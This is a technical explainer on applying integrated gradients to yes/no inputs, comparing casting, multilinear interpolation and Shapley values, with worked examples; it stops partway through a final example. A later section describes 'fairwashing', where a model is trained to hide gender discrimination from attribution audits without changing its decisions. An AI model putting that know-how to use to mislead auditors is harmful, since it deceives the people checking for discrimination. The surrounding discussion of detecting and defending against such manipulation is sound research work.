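# Integrated gradients for binary and categorical inputs

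## Integrated gradients and the problem with yes/no inputs

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It compares the input with a reference input and divides the difference between the model's two outputs among the input's features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG for neural networks and tried it on models for images, text and molecules. IG adds up gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. It therefore needs features that can change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, and a yes/no feature such as whether a house has a swimming pool doesn't meet that requirement.

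Many data tables contain a lot of yes/no inputs like these. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) explains a model's predictions of house prices in Bangalore. The model had 38 input features, all binary except floor area and number of bedrooms.

### Dividing a difference between two predictions

Take a much smaller price model, with floor area $a$ in hundreds of square metres, a pool indicator $p$ that is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a price in thousands of dollars:

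$$f(a,p) = 20 + 60a + 10ap.$$

A house of 200 square metres with a pool has a price of 160, and a house of 100 square metres without one has a price of 80. The large house is the target, the input to explain, and the small house is the baseline, the input to compare it with. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the difference of 80 between area and pool. The product term makes this division hard because the pool adds 10 to the price of the small house but 20 to the price of the large one.

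Changing the baseline changes the difference in model output that integrated gradients divides among the features. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and scores near zero, such as a black picture. Tabular data rarely has such a neutral baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar of zero is fatal, even though zero seems a natural way to represent "absent". With a baseline of zero, a patient who had that reading would get an attribution of zero for it, because the input and baseline would be the same.

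Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the all-zeros vector, the population mean and random draws from the training data among the common choices of baseline. The mean is an odd choice for yes/no features because it is usually neither 0 nor 1. If 30% of houses have a pool, the baseline house has 0.3 of a pool. Hama and colleagues used real houses as both the target and the baseline. From the 20 nearest houses that differed from the target in at least 12 features, they chose the one whose predicted price differed most. A baseline can also limit which features receive attribution. For a refused loan, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the whole attribution goes to features the applicant can change.

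### The formula

Write $x$ for the target and $x'$ for the baseline. The IG attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from baseline to target. The integral is the model's average slope in feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to target. For the two houses, the line is $a = 1 + t$, $p = t$. The slope in area is $60 + 10t$, which averages 65, and the slope in the pool indicator is $10 + 10t$, which averages 15. Both features change by 1, so the attribution is 65 for area and 15 for the pool.

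The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ comes from the chain rule. Along the line, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and each term of that sum is one feature's share. The formula that Hama and colleagues print omits the factor, so it gives only average slopes. This makes no difference in the house example, because both distances are 1. But if area is measured in single square metres, the average slope is 0.65 and the distance is 100, so without the factor area would get \$650 instead of \$65,000. The factor also makes the attribution zero for any feature with the same value in both inputs, and it provides the minus sign when a binary feature goes from 1 to 0.

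For a real network nobody solves the integral exactly. The usual substitute is a sum over $m$ equal steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \tfrac{s}{m}(x - x')\Bigr).$$

With four steps, the house example gives 66.25 for area and 16.25 for the pool, a total of 82.5 instead of 80. With 100 steps, it gives 65.05 and 15.05, a total of 80.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to compare the two and add steps if the gap is too large. This checks only the arithmetic, because the sum can converge even when the line passes through inputs that make no sense.

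### Other paths, and what the axioms pin down

The straight line is one route among many. For any path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the target, one can define

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt,$$

and any attribution of this form is a path method. Path methods have a property called completeness: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The reason is that summing the integrands over all features gives the rate of change of $f$ along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

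The 2017 paper required only that the model be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out that this is too weak to guarantee completeness, and proved completeness for models of bounded steepness that are differentiable at almost every point of the path. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$, so IG from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ does not exist for it. With continuous features, the path would follow that line only by coincidence, but it always does when two yes/no features both switch from 0 to 1.

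Three more axioms recur in this literature:

- *Dummy*: a feature that the model ignores gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the attribution for $\alpha f + \beta g$ is $\alpha$ times the attribution for $f$ plus $\beta$ times the attribution for $g$.
- *Symmetry*: suppose that swapping two features never changes the output, and that the two have equal values in the target and equal values in the baseline. Then they get equal attributions.

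Every path method satisfies dummy and linearity, but not all satisfy symmetry. Lerma and Lucas take $f = x_1 x_2$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The attribution of $x_1$ is then the area under the path and that of $x_2$ is the area above it, so a path that runs below the diagonal violates symmetry by giving $x_1$ less than half of the total.

The main theorem on which methods satisfy these axioms comes from economics, where the problem is to divide a joint cost among several agents. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, state the conditions: the cost function is smooth, starts at zero and never falls as demand grows, and no agent's share is negative. Under those conditions, the methods that satisfy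 completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, which use paths where no feature reverses direction.

Sundararajan and colleagues extended this to neural networks, claiming that only path methods have these properties. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false as worded. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and methods whose paths double back then satisfy the axioms too. The result holds with one more axiom, which says that no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to target.

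The 2017 paper's second uniqueness claim, that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry, was nearly right too. Lerma and Lucas proved that when two features have the same baseline value and the same target value, a single smooth path along which both features are always changing preserves symmetry only if it keeps them equal at every point. If the features differ in either value, the axiom doesn't apply and the path need not be straight. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) fixed this by adding affine scale invariance, the requirement that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the attributions. IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

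Symmetry alone allows attributions that differ substantially from IG's, as a path from the 2023 version of the same paper shows. Each feature follows $x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. For $f = x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1, \tfrac12)$, this path attributes 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while IG attributes 0.25 to each.

When several yes/no features switch from 0 to 1, they share the same starting and ending values, so Lerma and Lucas's result applies, and a single symmetric path must keep them equal throughout. The path passes through points where every amenity is a quarter, half or three quarters present, which is awkward for yes/no inputs.

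### The Shapley value

Averaging over many paths is another way to get symmetry. To compute Shapley values, we switch features from baseline to target one at a time, record how much the output changes at each switch, and average each feature's change over all $n!$ orders. If we switch area first, it adds 60 and the pool then adds 20. If we switch the pool first, it adds 10 and area then adds 70. The averages are 65 for area and 15 for the pool, the same as for IG.

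They needn't agree. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and target $(1,3)$. On the straight line $(t, 3t)$ the smaller value is always $x_1$, so the slope is 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, and IG gives $x_1$ the whole difference of 1 and $x_2$ nothing. Now switch one feature at a time. Whichever goes first changes nothing, because the other is still 0, and whichever goes second raises the minimum to 1. Over the two orders each feature averages 1/2. The paper calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems fair: $x_1$ is the bottleneck all along the line, but neither feature achieves anything alone. (Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar example with target $(5,1)$ and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. That is a slip. The correct values are again 1/2 each.)

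Both methods come from cost sharing, with features in place of agents, feature values in place of their demands and the model's output in place of the cost. The Shapley value as used here corresponds to the Shapley–Shubik method of 1971, which adds each agent's whole demand at once. IG corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974, which treats every small unit of demand as a separate player. Sundararajan and Najmi describe how the two are linked. If each feature's change is divided into $m$ equal micro-steps, the Shapley value can be computed with every micro-step as a separate player. As $m$ grows, the paths given by the random orders concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth model the result converges to IG.

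In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin identified the axioms that separate the two families, given additivity, dummy and indifference to units. Adding the rule that an agent who demands more never pays less leads to the methods that average over orders. Adding instead the rule that everyone pays the same price per unit whenever the cost depends only on total demand leads to Aumann–Shapley. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ rises from 0 at $(0,0)$ to 216 at $(5,1)$. IG follows the second rule and divides the 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, as 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

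A price per unit makes sense for electricity or floor area, but it is harder to define a unit of swimming pool other than the whole pool.

### What goes wrong between 0 and 1

A point is a corner if all its binary features are 0 or 1, and an interior point if at least one is strictly between 0 and 1. Only corners are valid inputs. If the baseline and target differ in $k \geq 1$ binary features, every point between them on the straight line is an interior point, and IG takes its gradients at these points.

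Some models have no output for inputs between the allowed values. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) study a Parkinson's disease classifier whose genetic inputs take the values 0, 1 and 2. The model looks up a learned vector for each value and has none for 0.7, so the IG integral is undefined on the raw inputs.

An ordinary network is more treacherous, since it will multiply 0.7 by a weight as readily as 1 and return a number. But training compares its predictions with data at corners only. Nothing in the data fixes what the network does in between. Suppose a second price model is

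$$g(a,p) = f(a,p) + 120\,a\,p(1-p).$$

The extra term vanishes at $p = 0$ and at $p = 1$, so $f$ and $g$ give the same price for every house that could exist, and we could not distinguish them with any data set. Along the straight line, however, the extra term shifts 20 of the attribution from the pool to area. IG gives 65 for area and 15 for the pool in $f$, but 85 and −5 in $g$. The pool therefore appears to lower the price, even though a pool raises the price of every house in $g$.

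None of the axioms rules this out. The attributions for $g$ still add up to 80. The 2017 paper also requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions, but "all inputs" includes houses with half a pool, where $f$ and $g$ differ. The Shapley values are 65 and 15 for both models because they depend only on the outputs at the corners. IG loses faithfulness for $g$, in the sense of how well an attribution reflects what the model does at inputs that can occur.

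The bulge in $g$ is deliberately large, and a trained network may have a much smaller one. But Niwarthana and colleagues found some evidence that the concern is real. They moved the path into the space of learned vectors, where gradients exist, and found large and variable gradients on the parts of it away from observed genotypes.

Corners can also be unrealistic, because switching features one at a time may produce a combination that no real house has. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that such combinations could distort Shapley values. This is a milder problem, since the model was at least built to take yes/no inputs.

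Hama and colleagues describe three ways to apply IG when some features are binary. Casting runs IG on the model as it is and treats each binary feature as a real number from 0 to 1. Multilinear interpolation replaces the model at interior points with a weighted average of its values at the corners and runs IG on the replacement. A jump path switches each binary feature at a single moment while the continuous features move smoothly, and credits the feature with the change in output across its jump.

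## Casting 0/1 inputs to the range from 0 to 1

Casting changes the data type of the binary inputs but not the model. Software computes gradients only for floating-point numbers, so we first convert every yes to 1.0 and every no to 0.0. We then apply IG as usual, averaging the gradients over equal steps along the line from the baseline to the input and multiplying by each feature's change, which for a binary feature is 1, 0 or −1.

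Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) for applicants who have both a job and a guarantor, and 0 (refuse) for everyone else. One formula for this is $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is the job and $x_2$ is the guarantor. The baseline is an applicant with neither, $(0,0)$, and the target is an applicant with both, $(1,1)$. With ten steps, we compute gradients for an applicant with a tenth of a job and a tenth of a guarantor, then two tenths of each, and so on up to the target. The slope in $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so the ten slopes run from 0.1 to 1 and average 0.55. The guarantor also gets 0.55, so the attributions total 1.1, although the outputs at the target and baseline differ by 1. With 500 steps, the number Hama and colleagues used for house prices, each feature gets 0.501, close to the exact value of 1/2.

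The range from 0 to 1 is a convention. IG doesn't depend on a feature's units, so coding a feature as −1 and +1 gives it the same attribution as coding it as 0 and 1, as long as the recoding doesn't change the model's output anywhere in the range.

### Cost

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's gradient, gives the slopes in all features at once, so IG can use the same points on the line for every feature. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes this point in recommending IG as a way to explain, with little computation, why two runs of a forecasting system disagree. With 500 steps, IG needs 500 gradient computations, whether the two inputs differ in 2 binary features or 200.

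Accuracy at a fixed number of steps depends a little on $k$, the number of binary features that differ. For a product of $k$ features that all switch from 0 to 1, the attributions from $m$ steps add up to about $1 + k/(2m)$ instead of 1. With 500 steps, the excess is 0.2% for two features and 3.6% for 36. Computing the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end removes nearly all of this excess.

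Hama and colleagues considered all three remedies and chose casting, mostly for its speed. Multilinear interpolation, as they define it, needs the model's output at every combination of the binary features, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. A jump path needs an order in which the features jump. They saw no principled way to choose one order, and averaging over all of them takes a lot of computation. For two houses that differ in 12 binary features, there are 4,096 combinations and about 479 million orders. The Bangalore model has 36 binary features, which give about 69 billion combinations.

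The argument about computation is strong for 36 features but not for 12. Most models can quickly produce the 4,096 predictions needed for 12 features, and Hama and colleagues used 120,000 samples to compute Shapley estimates for the same houses.

Their other reason is that many models already turn booleans into real numbers during fitting, so casting requires no change to the model. This doesn't make the results more trustworthy, because the inputs are still only 0.0 or 1.0 during fitting.

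Researchers were casting 0/1 inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before anyone discussed it as a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a chemistry network whose inputs mark each atom's element with a 1 in the appropriate column, and used all zeros as the baseline. Halfway along the line from the baseline to the molecule, a carbon atom has 0.5 in the carbon column and 0 in the other element columns. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, scales up the encoded features of a molecular graph from zero in the same way. It justifies the zero baseline on the grounds that the networks output "no pattern present" there. This justification doesn't cover the inputs between the baseline and the molecule.

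### Models that agree on every valid input

The lender could have used a different formula, with the same kind of extra term as the second house-price model:

$$u_c(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2 + c\,x_1(1-x_1)x_2.$$

The extra term is zero for every possible applicant, so $c$ never affects a decision. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where both features equal $t$, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial u_c}{\partial x_1} = t + c\,(t - 2t^2), \qquad \frac{\partial u_c}{\partial x_2} = t + c\,(t - t^2).$$

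Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac c6$ for the job and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac c6$ for the guarantor.

| $c$ | Job | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

Requiring the model's output to be sensible between the corners does not exclude all the bad cases. For $c$ between −1 and 1, the output stays between 0 and 1 and never falls when either input rises, but the job's share still ranges from a third to two thirds.

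With $c=-1$ the formula simplifies to $x_1^2x_2$, and the shares of 2/3 and 1/3 match the exponents 2 and 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents when the baseline is zero. Its example is $x_1^{100}x_2$, where $x_1$ gets 100/101 of the total. The paper describes this as equitable and calls the Shapley value's equal split "naive". That is reasonable for continuous quantities, since doubling $x_1$ has a far larger effect than doubling $x_2$. But for yes/no features, $0^{100} = 0$ and $1^{100} = 1$, so the exponent determines almost the whole attribution without affecting any prediction.

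The attributions can change by any amount. Adding $c\,x_i(1-x_i)x_j$ to a model transfers $c/6$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ when both switch from 0 to 1, and leaves the other features' attributions unchanged. With enough such terms, we can produce any list of attributions with the right total without changing the model's prediction on any valid input. The only exception is when just one feature differs between the two inputs, because completeness then assigns it the whole change in the model's output.

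Even the total is uncertain if the user chooses an interior point as the baseline, such as the population average. Suppose half of all applicants have a job and half have a guarantor. The output at the baseline $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac c8$, so the difference to divide between the inputs is $\tfrac34 - \tfrac c8$, which depends on $c$.

This bears on implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for it by noting that different settings of a network's parameters can give the same function. Training could end at any of these settings, depending on how it started, and that shouldn't affect the attributions. They rejected DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation partly because both methods violate this requirement.

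If only corners count as inputs, IG with casting violates implementation invariance too. Two training runs on yes/no data can end with $u_{-1}$ and $u_1$, which give every applicant the same output, yet their attributions would differ on whether the job or the guarantor mattered more. IG still satisfies the axiom as worded, because the two formulas differ at interior points. But the original argument for the axiom was that attributions shouldn't depend on accidents of training, and the values at interior points are such an accident.

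### Ties

A different problem arises for $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which approves anyone with a job, a guarantor or both. The two inputs are equal along the whole line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so IG is undefined, but software still returns an answer.

To see which answer, write the maximum using ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + x_2.$$

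All along the line, the input to the ReLU is 0, the only point where its slope is undefined. Common libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow use a slope of 0 there, so the job gets an attribution of 0 and the guarantor gets 1. If a programmer writes the same function as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$, the job gets 1 and the guarantor gets 0. The two formulas agree everywhere, including at inputs between 0 and 1, so implementation invariance fails in its original sense.

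The usual check, comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in outputs, doesn't catch this. The ReLU's input doesn't change along the line, so whatever slope the software uses is multiplied by a total change of zero, and the attributions still add up to 1.

Trained networks will rarely contain exact ties, because learned weights are rarely exactly equal, but near ties are enough to cause trouble. IG gives $x_1$ all the credit for $\max(1.001x_1,\, 0.999x_2)$ and $x_2$ all the credit for $\max(0.999x_1,\, 1.001x_2)$, though the two models' outputs differ by at most 0.002 at any corner. The Shapley values are within 0.002 of 1/2 in both cases.

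Lundstrom and colleagues give a similar example in which the target changes instead of the model. The model is $|y_1-y_2|$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The attribution of $y_1$ is −1 for the target $(1, 1+\varepsilon/2)$ and +1 for $(1, 1-\varepsilon/2)$. (The paper reverses the signs, which doesn't affect the argument.) The two targets are only $\varepsilon$ apart and have the same output, but the attribution jumps by 2 however small $\varepsilon$ is. With continuous features, a target would land near the jump only by chance, but when two yes/no features both switch on, the target is $(1,1)$, exactly where the jump is.

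Smooth models don't behave like this. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if a model's slope in a feature is at most $M$ and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, then moving the target by a distance $\delta$ changes that feature's attribution by at most $(M + wL/2)\,\delta$, where $w$ is the width of the feature's range (1 for a 0/1 feature).

This suggests smoothing the network. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, is a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* replaces every ReLU in a network with softplus and proves that IG for the smoothed network converges to IG for the original. The result also covers maxima, which can be written with ReLU. The theorem requires the line to stay where the original network is smooth, except at isolated points. The line can therefore cross a kink at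 a single point but cannot run along one, as it does in a tie.

The slope of softplus at zero is 1/2 for every $\alpha$, so after smoothing, both ways of writing $\max(x_1,x_2)$ give 1/2 to each tied feature, the same as the Shapley value. A maximum of three tied features, built from two nested maxima, gives 1/3 to each. Splitting ties equally looks like a good convention, but smoothing doesn't fully restore implementation invariance. Applying ReLU twice is the same as applying it once, but if we smooth both copies, the slope at zero is 1/3. With a doubled ReLU in the first formula for the maximum, the job gets 1/3 and the guarantor 2/3.

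### When casting is safe

Casting is safe for features that don't interact with any others. If the model is a sum $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the attribution of a binary feature that switches on is the integral of $f_i'$ from 0 to 1, which is $f_i(1)-f_i(0)$. The curve can do anything in between, because every rise and fall that doesn't last cancels out. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, note that IG and the Shapley value agree for all such models when the pieces are differentiable. (They also agree for multilinear functions, such as the plain product $x_1x_2$.)

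A weaker guarantee holds for a much more useful class, models of the form

$$f(x) = h\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j\Bigr),$$

where $h$ is differentiable and increasing. Logistic regression is one of these. The slope of $f$ in feature $i$ is $\beta_i h'$, and at any given point $h'$ is the same for all features. Averaging along the line therefore gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{\beta_i(x_i-x'_i)}{\sum_j \beta_j(x_j-x'_j)}\,\bigl(f(x)-f(x')\bigr),$$

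as long as the denominator isn't zero. Each feature gets a share of the change in proportion to its own term in the weighted sum.

Hama and colleagues prove that the resulting ranking is the best order for switching features from their baseline values to their target values, one at a time, to raise the prediction as quickly as possible. After each switch, the prediction is $h$ applied to the baseline's sum plus the terms added so far. Adding the largest terms first makes every intermediate prediction as high as it can be. IG and the Shapley value both sort the features by these terms.

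The two methods can still assign different amounts. Let the probability that the lender approves an applicant be a logistic function of $-2 + 3x_1 + x_2$. It is 0.119 for an applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor and 0.881 for one with both. IG splits the difference of 0.762 in the ratio 3 to 1, giving 0.571 to the job and 0.190 to the guarantor. The Shapley values are 0.612 and 0.150. Both methods attribute more to the job than to the guarantor, but the gap is larger with the Shapley values.

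We should trust the amounts from IG less when $h$ is learned than when it is fixed in advance. In logistic regression $h$ is fixed, so the predictions at the corners determine the weights and therefore the shares. When $h$ is learned, those predictions determine only the ranking of the features. For example, suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 2 with the first alone, 1 with the second alone and 3 with both. If the weights are 2 and 1 and $h(z)=z$, IG gives 2 and 1. The same outputs also fit weights of 3 and 2 with a smooth increasing $h$ that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 2, 3 and 5, and IG then gives 1.8 and 1.2.

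The ranking is also not preserved if $h$ is flat in places. The single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+x_2-3)$ outputs 1 for an applicant with both a job and a guarantor and 0 for everyone else, just like $x_1x_2$. Along the line, it outputs 0 until $t = 3/4$, after which its slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 1. IG therefore gives the job 3/4 and the guarantor 1/4. Swapping the weights 3 and 1 reverses the attributions without changing any decision.

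### How trained networks behave between valid inputs

This neuron is more worrying than the polynomials above, since ReLU networks consist of such neurons and training could plausibly produce it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training procedures use, may help. If the neuron's output weight stays at 1, the smallest weights that reproduce the lender's rule exactly are 1 and 1, which give an even split. But a large network has many neurons that can compensate for one another, and it isn't obvious that weight decay favours even splits there.

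Feng and colleagues compared IG with the Shapley value in simulations. They trained a ReLU network on 10,000 noisy samples from a sum of five functions of one variable each, for which the two methods agree exactly, and then explained 100 of the network's predictions. The methods differed on the trained network because it only approximated the sum and introduced slight interactions, but the researchers judged the discrepancies to be small. In a second simulation with eight variables, one variable appeared only by itself and in a plain product, so the methods should have agreed on it too. Their results for the trained network again differed somewhat.

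These results probably overstate how well casting works. The variables were continuous and uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, so the training data covered the region that the paths passed through. With 0/1 inputs, that region would have contained no data.

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) study how far someone could change a model's gradients on purpose without changing its predictions on real data. They observe that real data usually occupy a thin surface inside the space of possible inputs, and that training fixes the model's slopes along this surface but not the slopes that point away from it. Suppose the surface has $d$ dimensions and the whole space has $D$. They prove that, for any chosen target gradients, there is another model with identical outputs on the surface whose gradients there match the target with a mean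 squared error of at most $d/D$, on a suitable scale.

Their theorem covers plain gradients, gradients times inputs and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not IG. If all inputs are yes/no, however, the valid inputs are isolated points and $d$ is 0, so the gradients at those points can take any values. The terms $c\,x_i(1-x_i)x_j$ extend this freedom to IG.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that discriminates by gender. The bank scores each applicant as 0.9 times gender (+1 for men, −1 for women) plus 0.1 times income, in suitable units. It then introduces a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The added term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the slopes are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes.

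If we use IG on this score to compare a man with a woman whose income is one unit lower, gender gets 1.8, the same as before the manipulation. Income gets 400.1 and taxes get −400, so gender looks negligible beside them. The Shapley values equal these IG attributions because the score is linear. Using only valid values of each feature doesn't help against this trick, which relies on impossible combinations of income and taxes.

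If the bank used a second yes/no feature, it could hide gender from IG in another way. With gender recoded as 0 and 1, a term of the form $c\,x_1(1-x_1)x_2$ can move gender's whole attribution onto the other feature whenever both change from 0 to 1, without changing the Shapley values. An auditor who thought to query the model at a gender of 0.5 could detect the term.

Nobody can write down the right extra term for a neural network by hand, so Anders and colleagues train the manipulated model instead. They penalize it for departing from either the original model's outputs or the explanation they want it to have. The resulting networks closely reproduced the chosen explanations while giving nearly the same outputs as the originals, including on test data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) used a similar penalty to push the gradients of image classifiers toward a meaningless patch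 of pixels in the top left corner. Accuracy stayed the same, but gradient-based explanations became significantly worse at finding the pixels that mattered. The penalty also harmed methods whose output it hadn't directly targeted.

Anders and colleagues also propose a defence that keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the data surface. For continuous data, this makes explanations considerably harder to manipulate. For yes/no inputs, it would leave none of the gradient, because the possible inputs are isolated points with no directions along which the data vary.

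All of these manipulations were deliberate. They prove that accurate predictions at valid inputs don't guarantee meaningful slopes between them, but they don't show how bad the slopes are in a network that nobody has tampered with. There is less evidence on that, but it is more reassuring. In the Bangalore house-price model, which Hama and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, casting ranked the features nearly as well as Shapley estimates did.

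## Multilinear interpolation between the valid inputs

Multilinear interpolation avoids the main weakness of casting by replacing the model's outputs at interior points with weighted averages of its outputs at the corners.

With one binary feature, this means drawing a straight line between two values. A house with a quarter of a pool gets three quarters of the price without a pool plus a quarter of the price with one. For several binary features, let $B$ be the set of them and let $z$ be a list of zeros and ones, one for each feature in $B$. Write $f(z, x_C)$ for the model's output when the binary features take the values in $z$ and the continuous features keep their values from $x$. The interpolated model is

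$$g(x) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}^B} f(z, x_C)\prod_{j\in B} x_j^{z_j}(1-x_j)^{1-z_j}.$$

In the weight of each corner, the exponents select the factor $x_j$ if feature $j$ is 1 at that corner and $1-x_j$ if it is 0.

Each weight is the probability of drawing the corner $z$ if we set each binary feature $j$ to 1 independently with probability $x_j$, so $g(x)$ is the model's expected output. For example, suppose an applicant has a value of 0.3 for the job feature and 0.6 for the guarantor feature. We draw both with probability 0.18, the job alone with 0.12, the guarantor alone with 0.42 and neither with 0.28. The lender approves only applicants with both, so $g = 0.18$.

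At a corner every coin is certain to land one way, so $g$ equals $f$ there. Everywhere else $g$ depends only on $f$'s outputs at the corners, which corrects the attributions that went wrong under casting. The formulas $u_c$ for the lender's rule agree at all four corners, so they have the same interpolation, $x_1x_2$, and the job and the guarantor get 1/2 each, whatever $c$ is. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+x_2-3)$ has the same interpolation and the same even split. The house-price model with the hidden bulge has the same interpolation as the model without it, so the pool's attribution goes from −5 back to 15. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ the interpolation is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which is smooth, and each feature gets 1/2 however a programmer writes the maximum.

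This interpolation also makes the signs of the attributions trustworthy. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015), which uses the interpolation itself as a prediction model, proves that $g$ rises with a feature everywhere if and only if switching that feature on raises the output at every setting of the others. So if a pool raises the price of every possible house, it can't get a negative attribution.

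Other interpolations also match the model at the corners. The same paper notes that many sets of weights add up to 1 and give $x$ as the weighted average of the corners. One reason to prefer the multilinear weights, though not a proof that they are right, is that they have the highest entropy, meaning that they spread as evenly over the corners as those conditions allow.

### Owen's theorem

The interpolation comes from game theory, where a game assigns a value to every group of players. Each group corresponds to a corner of a cube, and Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended the function from the corners to the whole cube. Here the players are the features that change, and the value $v(S)$ of a group $S$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their target values and the others have their baseline values.

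Suppose that the baseline and target differ in $k$ binary features and in nothing else. Recode each of those features so that 0 is its baseline value and 1 its target value, which doesn't affect the interpolation. Because $g$ is linear in $x_i$, its slope in $x_i$ is the value of $g$ with $x_i = 1$ minus its value with $x_i = 0$. In terms of the coins, this is the expected change in output from switching on feature $i$ after we have tossed for all the others. On the straight line from baseline to target every coin has the same probability $t$, so

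$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(t,\dots,t) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{k-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

IG integrates this from 0 to 1. The bracket doesn't depend on $t$, and for a group of size $s$ the integral of the weight is

$$\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{k-1-s}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(k-1-s)!}{k!}.$$

Now count orders. If we switch the features one at a time, there are $s!\,(k-1-s)!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, out of $k!$ in all. The integral is therefore the share of orders in which feature $i$ makes that particular change, and the sum is its Shapley value. (The same equality follows from letting each feature switch at an independent random time.)

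Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) point out in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that taking the slopes only at the midpoint $t = \tfrac12$, rather than along the whole line, gives a different quantity, the Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally. For a product of three features, each slope at the midpoint is 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, although the output changes by 1.

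### An example with both answers

Let $f(x_1,x_2) = 2^{x_1}\cdot 3^{x_2}$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and target $(1,1)$. Switching on $x_1$ doubles the output and switching on $x_2$ triples it. The outputs at the corners are 1 with neither feature, 2 with $x_1$ alone, 3 with $x_2$ alone and 6 with both, so there is a difference of $6-1=5$ to divide between the two features.

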